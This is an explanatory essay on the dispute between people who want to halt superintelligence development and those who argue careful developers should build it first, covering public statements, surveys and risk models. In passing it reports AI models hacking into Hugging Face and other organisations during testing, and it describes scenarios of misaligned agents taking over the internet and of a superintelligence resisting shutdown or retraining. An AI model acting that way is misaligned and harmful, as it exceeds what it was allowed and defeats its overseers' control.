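# Halting AI or Building It Carefully First: The Split Among Those Who Warn of Its Dangers

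## Who the two camps are and what they agree on

Many of the people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, but they disagree about what to do. The halt camp wants companies and governments to stop working towards the most powerful systems, at least until someone can show that those systems are safe. The careful builders want responsible developers to stay at or near the front of AI development, because they expect that otherwise rival nations or malicious people will build the most powerful systems first.

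In this dispute, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable models of the day. Restraint is unilateral when one company or country slows or stops while its rivals remain free to go on, and coordinated when several rivals slow or stop together under an agreement. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

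### The shared starting point

Both camps expect AI to overtake people, possibly within a few years. An academic who attended a meeting of the safety non-profit FAR.AI in October 2026 writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are confident AI won't be able to do soon. The leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier developers. That would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. The signatories see a real risk that AI's capabilities would then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

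Alignment remains unsolved, and recent incidents have made the problem more concrete. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes two disclosures from July 2026: OpenAI's models had broken into the servers of the start-up Hugging Face, and three of Anthropic's models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Some observers noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails in these cases, which makes them weaker evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

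ABC7 describes two broad groups of feared catastrophes. In one, a self-improving AI ends up controlling people. In the other, a rogue state or criminal group uses AI to do enormous harm, for instance by creating and spreading a deadly disease. Loss of control is the fear that most distinguishes the people in this dispute. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment non-profit, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

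There is also wide agreement that faster AI progress is more dangerous. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters wrote that it raises the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. The experts' forecasts implied that the risk of a deadly global catastrophe is five times as high if AI progress is rapid as it is if progress is slow.

### The statements of 2023 and 2025

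Two short public documents show where the agreement stops. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released the first, *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, signed it. So did the heads of the three leading companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but none from Meta did, as *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics* noted that day.

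The sentence ranks a danger but proposes no remedy, so a chief executive about to approve another training run could sign it, and so could a campaigner for a ban. It left out the demand for a pause on large AI experiments, which an open letter had made shortly before.

The second document, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, does propose a remedy. Published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, it calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Hinton and Bengio among the first to sign, along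 with Steve Wozniak, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025) that he had personally offered the text to the heads of all the US frontier companies and that none chose to sign.

The demand would not restrict existing AI, and many signatories say they want more AI tools for medicine and science. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, described it in Hardin's release as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures. Some people in the halt camp would never build superintelligence, while others would build it once it is safe. Commenters on Tegmark's post placed the campaign groups Stop AI and PauseAI on opposite sides of this disagreement, but several saw no practical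 difference between the two for now, since both need a moratorium first.

A missing signature also doesn't prove that someone wants to race. In the same discussion, Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said he declined to sign because he found the statement vague, saw no agreed definition of superintelligence, and expected a prohibition to push companies or nations into developing AI in secret. His complaint about definitions has some merit. The statement's preamble describes systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release says "most", and the difference could matter a good deal with today's models. Tegmark answers that lawyers and experts can settle the wording once there is political will for a ban.

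Another commenter had signed in 2023 and would gladly have signed the 2025 text if it had contained only the safety condition. He objected to requiring public approval, citing the smallpox vaccine and seat-belt laws as good things that many people had opposed.

### Tegmark's two camps and the positions between them

Tegmark used the 2025 statement to divide the AI safety community into two camps. Camp A would "race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically argue that superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B says "don't race", because the result would be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal. Tegmark adds that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those that keep untested medicines off the market.

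The careful builders correspond roughly to Camp A and the halt camp to Camp B, but many readers disliked the scheme. Some feared that it would turn a difference of opinion into a feud. One said that in the United States, doubt about climate change had grown even as the evidence mounted, because the question had become one of identity. Others answered that the two groups want incompatible things and that politeness had been hiding this. Both views can be right, because the disagreement about policy is real whether or not people make it part of their identity.

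The other objection is that Tegmark's division is inaccurate. One commenter complained that it leaves out a position several people hold, which is to work for global coordination, invest in safety in case that fails, and not ask a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, recasts the choice as one between two plans that a person can support together. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement and build aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make the transition go as well as possible even if the race continues. The post argues that even people with more faith in Plan 2 should put money into Plan 1, because it currently receives far less. It suggests that some builders don't do this because they want status and have talked themselves into believing that, as the safest developers, they must build superintelligence first.

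Since then, more people have taken positions between the two camps. *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories include Amodei and Barak, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development across the whole frontier. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, describes "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", as a halt campaigner might. Altman wrote in September 2026 that pacing does not mean stopping, but that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", ABC7 reported. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, goes further and would delay superintelligence to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's researchers think that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough for the world to prepare.

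Company leaders are now asking a government to act, which weakens Tegmark's link between building and self-regulation, though they are asking for tools and not yet for binding limits. The camps still differ in what they do before an agreement is reached. Careful builders who want one keep training models in the meantime, which is the behaviour the halt camp thinks needs to end.

### Outside both camps

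People mostly use "doomer" to describe others rather than themselves. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, puts it in quotation marks when describing researchers who issue apocalyptic warnings. Tegmark says people often ask him whether he is "a boomer or a doomer", a question he thinks hides the distinction he cares about. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official who signed the 2025 statement, rejects the idea of a contest between "so called doomers and optimists". Outsiders also call people "extreme" or "moderate" alarmists, which prejudges whether the alarm is warranted.

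Plenty of people disagree with both camps. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to critics who say that the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. They object that the safety community has no standard argument for them to answer. Accelerationists want AI to advance faster, so they oppose both pacing and halting it. The Trump administration has also rejected calls for a slowdown. In September 2026, the president told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix (2026), *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

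Other sceptics suspect that the companies warn of danger to advertise how powerful their products are, or to get rules that would shut out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, and that researchers with no company ties are just as worried. The first point is good evidence of sincerity, although a sincere person can still misjudge what to do. The second point depends on surveys.

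### How many researchers share the fear

For the 2024 survey that Alexander relies on, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. And 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

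Earlier rounds of the survey show how much the wording can change such a number. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) explains that in 2023 the organisers gave each participant one of three similar questions about extinction. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the journal version that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. On one wording the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, which suggests that a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up. The 2024 result therefore does not establish that worry has grown. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a more basic criticism, that asking in these terms promotes the idea of an existential threat.

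An open-ended question produced very different results. When a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, 3.4% named existential risk and another 4.0% named alignment and control, Karanam reports. Malicious use came first, at 10.6%. The two surveys do not contradict each other, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more, day to day, about fraud or propaganda. But the second result is evidence against any suggestion that the whole profession lives in dread.

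Expertise in building AI also doesn't imply expertise in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. People who seek out the subject give much higher estimates of existential risk, though they are self-selected. At a public event on the topic at Harvard, the median estimate before the discussion was around 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

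A person's estimate of the risk also does not determine which camp they belong to. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. That figure combines two answers, slowing and stopping, that the camps would treat separately.

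### The questions that divide them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, writes in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* that many researchers foresee a catastrophe but keep working because they believe others would carry on if they quit. He concludes that everyone must stop. Careful builders start from the same observation and conclude that they should keep building AI themselves.

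It matters a great deal who builds superintelligence first if care improves the odds of aligning it, or if the main danger is what a hostile government or a criminal would do with the technology. If nobody can align it, a conscientious company's version is as deadly as a reckless one's, and a lead (the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next) helps only if its holder uses that time to stop.

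To agree to stop, rivals would need a way to verify that the others were complying. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. One reader of Tegmark's post thought such pessimism was premature because governments had barely tried to regulate AI, and a single informed government that took the matter seriously might be enough to change that.

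## The argument that careful people have a duty to build AI first

The careful builders' case for staying at the front implies that people who understand the danger of AI have a duty to build it themselves. Anyone who fully accepts this argument may come to see a job at a frontier developer as a sacred duty. Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, described and rejected this reasoning in his resignation post, which Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes. He wrote that his former colleagues understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk".

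Two Anthropic employees publicly confirmed parts of his account, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

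Step by step, the argument runs:

- Someone will build superintelligence whether or not careful people take part.
- The builder's care and values change how it turns out.
- Careful people can reach the front of the field.
- So if careful people abstain, they leave the future to the careless or the malicious.

### What each premise needs

The claim that someone will build superintelligence anyway is easy to believe if it means only that the others would continue if one company stayed out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) in 37 countries. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of these programmes.

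A duty to build depends on the stronger claim that nobody could stop the whole field either. If a general halt is possible, careful people might do more good by campaigning for one. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, argues that a halt is possible and that the main obstacle is world leaders' failure to realise the danger. There is also no urgent need to race if no other country plans to build AGI rapidly, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out.

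Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster depends on who builds AI, rather than being fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends, he says, on the developer's safeguards and tests. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is going on inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds that well-built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

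Anthropic has shown that a company with safety as its founding purpose can reach the front of AI development. It is less clear that such a company can stay there while remaining careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so reckless developers start with an advantage. It also warns that fear of a rival gaining a decisive lead could push otherwise responsible developers to cut corners.

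### From OpenAI's founding to Anthropic's

The argument is older than OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email, which came out in the lawsuit between the two men.

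Altman gave no reason for thinking that AI was unstoppable, but he saw that the people building it would need restraints. In June 2015 he proposed making safety "a first-class requirement" and giving researchers a financial stake that did not depend on what they built, which he thought would remove some of the conflict of interest. In a November email that OpenAI has since published, he suggested a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

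Once the organisation existed, its founders' distrust of DeepMind quickly became a reason to hurry. On launch day in December 2015, Musk told the staff that larger organisations outgunned them but "we have right on our side". By February he was writing that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He wanted to pay whatever it took to hire the best people, give them a strong sense of urgency, and achieve something significant within six to nine months.

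The founders also worried about malicious people, but they did not settle on a single answer. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, suggested in March 2016 that many AI agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check, which would be a reason to spread the technology widely. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, had written two months earlier that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous builder. He therefore expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to its goal. If a balance of power keeps people safe, careful builders need only keep up, whereas Sutskever's worry gives them a reason to get ahead and keep their methods to themselves.

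Later founders used the same reasoning against OpenAI. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) writes that DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and then of Musk's company xAI distrusted OpenAI. He treats this history as evidence that each company really does think it important for humanity that it build superintelligence first. Coxon followed part of this path when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He then decided that he could not trust any company to build such systems.

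Each group of founders may have thought they were justified, since they were comparing themselves with a developer they distrusted. But their efforts also left the world with four well-funded competitors where it might have had one.

### The race to the top

Amodei's version of the argument puts less weight on arriving first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September, Amodei (2026) argues that if careful companies held back, people would lose the benefits of AI or authoritarian governments would end up controlling it, but that going too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has looked for "a middle way" by trying to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially. It hopes to start what he calls a race to the top, in which companies compete on safety.

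He returned to the phrase in November to deny that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". The idea is to change how rivals behave. If a company invents a safety technique and publishes it, others can copy it at once. If it adopts a responsible practice, it becomes more attractive to talented people who care about safety, and rivals who lose those people have a reason to adopt the practice too. Customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure, and when the company publishes detailed analyses of its risks, the public can supervise the industry better.

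Amodei's main example is hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a particular practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

This is plausible, but it comes from one interested party, who doesn't name the practices or say how many rivals adopted them. A company may become interested in a practice without adopting it. The pressure should also work best on measures that recruits can see and that a rival would rather adopt than lose recruits over. Publishing a risk report might qualify, but giving up several months of progress probably would not. Amodei now wants legislation that includes speed limits on AI's self-improvement, which suggests that he does not expect competition for talent to control the pace.

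He admits to "a real tension" in the theory. A leading company can do more to push the others to do better, but being ahead also speeds up the field. A company behind the leader still has some influence, though less, so a careful builder could in principle give up some speed without losing all of its influence.

His denial is also limited, because in the same essay he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still makes the older argument for getting there first, but applies it to countries. *Against racing to AGI* defines racing as acting primarily to speed up one's own development and so reach AGI before others. By this definition, a company could train frontier models without racing if it had a different main motive. But its rivals see only the models it releases, so they have the same reason to hurry whatever its motives.

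### When joining lowers the risk

A simple calculation shows what the argument needs. Suppose a careless company will lead the field unless a careful one enters and overtakes it. Let R be the risk of catastrophe if the careless company leads and C the risk if the careful one does. Let a be the chance that the careful company ends up leading, and d the risk it adds by speeding up the race. If it stays out, the total risk is R. If it joins, the total is a × C + (1 − a) × R + d. Joining therefore lowers the risk only if:

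a × (R − C) > d

If a = 0.4, R = 30% and C = 20%, staying out leaves a risk of 30%. Joining lowers it to 26% before counting the extra speed, so joining reduces the risk only if d is below 4 percentage points. These numbers are illustrative, but they are not far from builders' own estimates. Häggström notes that in 2023 Amodei put the risk at between 10% and 25%.

| Chance the careful company leads (a) | Risk under a careless leader (R) | Risk under a careful leader (C) | Joining helps only if the added risk (d) is below |
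|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 20% | 4 points |
| 10% | 30% | 20% | 1 point |
| 40% | 30% | 28% | 0.8 points |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | never |

The race to the top would make the condition easier to meet. If the careful company's example lowers the risk under a careless leader by 2 points, the company does some good even when it loses, and the limit on d in the first row rises from 4 points to 5.2. Even a company with no chance of leading could justify itself if its influence on the others lowered the risk by more than the speed it added raised it.

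Two other considerations make the condition harder to meet. If a careful company is already competing, a second one may mostly take the first one's place, so a should be only the extra chance that someone careful leads. And d has to include any risk added by making a halt less likely. Suppose there was a one-in-five chance of a halt that would have avoided the danger altogether, and the entry of another well-funded competitor eliminates that chance. That alone adds 6 points to d, more than the 4 points that joining gains.

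People inside a company may not make this calculation at all. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals who are each deciding when to deploy AGI, in a race where the winner takes everything. A rival who believes itself the safer of the two has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two rivals' chances of getting alignment right, which is the same quantity as R − C. The company deploys as soon as the AGI is worth more than:

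(investment − saviour premium) ÷ the company's own chance of success

Suppose the investment is 1 unit and a company gives itself an 80% chance of success. If it thinks its rival is equally safe, it waits until the AGI is worth 1.25 units. If it gives the rival only a 70% chance, and a catastrophe would cost 5 units, it deploys once the AGI is worth about 0.63 units. If a catastrophe would cost 10 units, the company would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it to stop the rival from going first.

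In Tan's model, the people most afraid of catastrophe and of their rivals' carelessness have the most reason to race. Tan calls this the "Saviour's Trap" and cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of people who reason this way. The company in the model compares only leading with following, so nothing in its decision corresponds to d. Both rivals can believe that they are the safer one, although at most one of them is right. The result rests on the strong assumptions that the loser gets nothing and that the rival will go ahead regardless. Amodei's account of the race to the top conflicts with the second, because it assumes that other companies respond to a good example.

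### Whether a careful builder gets a different result

If nobody can align superintelligence, C is as high as R and the benefit of joining is zero. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* takes this view. It argues that today's engineers, however well-meaning, lack the scientific understanding to make an AI do what they intend, so the AI's preferences would not be determined by who builds it.

Amodei believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But remarks by his own staff make his belief hard to rely on. Hubinger said Anthropic isn't clearly on track to get a plan for aligning superintelligence, and Marks said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

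A better reply doesn't require anyone to have solved alignment. A careful company in the lead might notice that its methods were failing and refuse to go further, while a careless one would carry on. C would then be lower than R because the careful company had stopped building. But this works only if the company really would stop and its rivals didn't then overtake it. The objection is also weaker for present-day systems that people might misuse, because a developer's safeguards clearly affect what a criminal can do with them.

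### How much a new entrant speeds up the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how competition affects the speed of AI companies. In the main scenario, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on the share of computing power that goes into research, they would take 69 months. Adding companies speeds each one up if the industry's total danger at a given level of research stays the same. If each new company adds its own danger, individual companies may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

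In the model, racing at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Making every company raise the share of its computing power that it uses for safety from 5% to 25% would cut the risk to 53.6%, while the common limit on research would cut it to 4.1%. Gan offers these figures, several of them taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, as illustrations rather than estimates of the real risk. If the proportions are roughly right, though, a careful company could devote much more computing power to safety than its rivals and still do more harm by making everyone hurry than good through its extra care.

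Careful builders answer that some speed is harmless or even useful. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several arguments of this kind. Safety work may go best just before someone builds a dangerous system, in which case the best strategy might be to get as close as possible and then stop. Work on AI's capabilities may also teach people things they need for alignment. Amodei similarly thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He compares studying those problems in such models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

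If he is right, an extra month is worth more now than it was then, and a company that sped AI up early but helps to slow it down later could do more good than harm overall. The early speedup still brought the dangerous period closer and left governments less time to prepare. Amodei also writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, because AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, including at Anthropic. So by his account d is probably larger now than when he founded the company, and the case for building depends more than it did on a willingness to slow down.

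### Who profits from the reasoning

People who accept the duty-to-build argument can keep doing prestigious and very well-paid work with a clear conscience. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was aiming for a stock-market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, repeats the story of a senior employee at an AI start-up who saw a 50% chance that AI would end life as we know it. When someone asked how he could keep building it, he replied, "in the meantime, I get to have a nice house and car".

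Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount*. This weakens the charge of greed, although someone who gives away a fortune can keep the influence and fame. There is also some reason to believe Coxon when he says the builders' fear is sincere. He left after four months, before any of his shares vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

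An argument can be right even if it suits the person making it. But nobody can measure a, C or d directly, and the people best placed to estimate them are employees with a large stake in the answer. Someone who wants to keep building can justify it by being only a little too optimistic about each one. In the worked example, the limit on d is 4 points, but it would be 1 point if the true chance of leading were 20% instead of 40% and the true gap between careful and careless leaders were 5 points instead of 10. This is a good reason to want estimates from people outside the companies.

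### Gambling with other people's lives

Even if a company lowers the total risk, it may have no right to impose the part it creates. Häggström asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has an even stronger obligation to hold back, because billions of lives are at stake, nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds, and AI companies, unlike the driver, have not asked the people they put at risk.

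He thinks democratic consent is missing. To obtain it, a country would need elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. He doesn't conclude that everyone on Earth must agree. Informed consent in medicine lets each patient refuse treatment, but technological progress would stop if every person could veto any large project that affected them, and a weaker rule would not really be informed consent.

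He also doubts that a company can simply pick an acceptable level of risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of AI development causing human extinction in return for its benefits, including protection from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

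A careful builder can reply that if other companies will take the gamble anyway, the public faces the risk without having agreed to it whether or not the careful company enters, and its entry only makes the danger smaller. This is a serious reply and may satisfy someone who judges actions purely by their results, but it assumes that nobody can stop the other companies. Häggström objects that a company which reasons "if we don't do it, then someone else will", and also follows its commercial incentives, is helping to create the situation it uses as an excuse.

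Amodei agrees that society must have a say in how people use AI, and argues that a slower pace would give the public more time to deliberate. But he considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", so the public would deliberate while the companies kept building.

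## The argument for halting development

If no one can make superintelligence safe, having careful people build it does not help. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and conclude that the whole world has to stop trying to build it.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can win

Engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs score well in training, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. They cannot reliably tell from those numbers what the system will do in a new kind of situation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this process does not produce AI that does what its operators intend. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead* compares AI engineers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, who had a well-understood machine and safety manuals,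 though they neglected the manuals. Nobody understands the inside of an AI system well enough to write such a manual.

People usually solve problems of this kind by trial and error. After a plane crash, engineers can study the wreckage and design a better plane. But a superintelligence with the wrong aims might stop its makers from switching it off or retraining it, and if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Since the first attempt has to work, Yudkowsky and Soares give today's researchers "almost no chance of success". If they are right, a company's good intentions or nationality would make no difference.

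The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are open to dispute. Developers do learn from the failures of today's models. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models hurt nobody and did little economic damage, yet it helped persuade Amodei that AI development must slow down. Nobody knows whether such lessons will carry over to a superintelligence. A technique that works on a system people can still overpower may fail on the first system they can't, and experiments on the weaker system cannot rule this out. This is a strong reason to distrust anyone who is confident of success, but a weaker reason to be nearly certain of failure, because some techniques might carry over.

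### What the halt camp asks for

Most people who favor a halt want it to end once someone can show that superintelligence is safe. PauseAI also wants powerful AI to remain under democratic control. The length of the halt would depend on how hard the problem is and how much proof people require. Katja Grace, who runs the surveys of AI researchers, wrote for AI Impacts in 2022 that the halt might be permanent for some systems if they turned out to be intrinsically unsafe.

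Other people would never build superintelligence, whatever the evidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky and Soares, who can sound as if they share this view, seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay, with help from a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses". He notes that they nevertheless propose a treaty of unlimited duration.

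David Krueger, an AI researcher who has spoken at protests for a pause, proposes a conditional pause. Company leaders would agree to it first, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world, each presumably on condition that the others did the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, describes a pause triggered by a danger sign. The United States and China would prepare the means to pause and agree in advance on the sign and on what methods of control they would need to see before resuming. People could keep using existing chatbots in the meantime. A careful builder could support either plan and keep working until its condition was met.

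The dialogue makes fun of the most common misreading of the halt camp. A supporter keeps explaining that she wants a joint pause, and her opponent keeps replying that China would win if America paused alone. She then quotes three real advocates. PauseAI says, "We are primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", and adds that China must sign it. In his book, Yudkowsky denies wanting any one country to "unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind". He wants enough major powers to say they are willing to halt that no country would lose out by agreeing. Krueger, after listing his steps, tells readers to "notice how no step here involves 'US unilaterally pauses'". He says he focuses on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating.

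None of these statements calls for a single company to stop while its rivals continue. But campaigners also make smaller requests that could have a similar effect. In May 2024, protesters in San Francisco held signs telling OpenAI's employees to quit. Grace's 2022 list of ways to slow AI begins with not devoting one's life or millions of dollars to advancing it, which requires no treaty. But if only conscientious people comply, the more careful companies may lose the most staff. Grace's essay includes a similar objection from the blogger Scott Alexander, that criticism mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful developers.

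### The 2023 letter and what followed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Thousands of people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

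Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little, and in an article for TIME that month he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt. When a Fox News correspondent put his warning that "literally everyone on earth will die" to the White House press secretary, some of the reporters in the room laughed, according to City Journal. City Journal's writer took the subject seriously but opposed a halt. He thought that much of the coming disruption was already unavoidable, because programmers had not yet found all the uses of existing models. He also saw no institution that could get every government to agree, so a slowdown in America might just let its rivals develop the technology first.

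None of the leading companies paused, and in July 2023 Musk announced a new one, xAI. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, had put his job on hold that May to found the protest movement PauseAI, and a year later its supporters demonstrated in thirteen countries.

Bostrom warns that if people ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, those who raised the alarm will lose credibility. People ignored the 2023 calls, and no catastrophe followed. Any loss of credibility did not stop Amodei and more than a thousand employees of frontier developers from asking in 2026 for ways to slow down.

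### What to do with the extra time

Amodei objects to the idea of a pause in 2023, when models were still weak, by asking "what would you do with the extra time?" Other opponents of a pause pointed to the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study and worked mostly on theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, led much of this work and later admitted that its efforts had failed. But one critic, in the discussion of the essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, disputed the claim that alignment research needs larger models.

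Amodei now sees a use for slowing down, because he considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that if researchers gained a year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, and used it for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

He also thinks there is less time to spare. In September 2026 he wrote that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet. He still wants companies to keep training models rather than halt, but to take enough time to align and safeguard them, and he wants outside evaluators to check that they have.

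*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) puts the question about extra time into mathematical form. It models a laboratory that pauses and then resumes its old path. Staying at the current level of capability has its own dangers, but they shrink as safety researchers learn more. If safety knowledge grows at a rate of m a month, a pause of δ months adds as much danger as the following number of months at the initial level:

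(1 − e^(−mδ)) ÷ m

If m is 0.1, research reduces the danger by roughly a tenth each month. A 12-month pause then adds only about 7 months' worth of danger, and the laboratory knows more when it moves on to riskier systems. If researchers learn nothing, m is zero, and the pause adds a full 12 months of danger.

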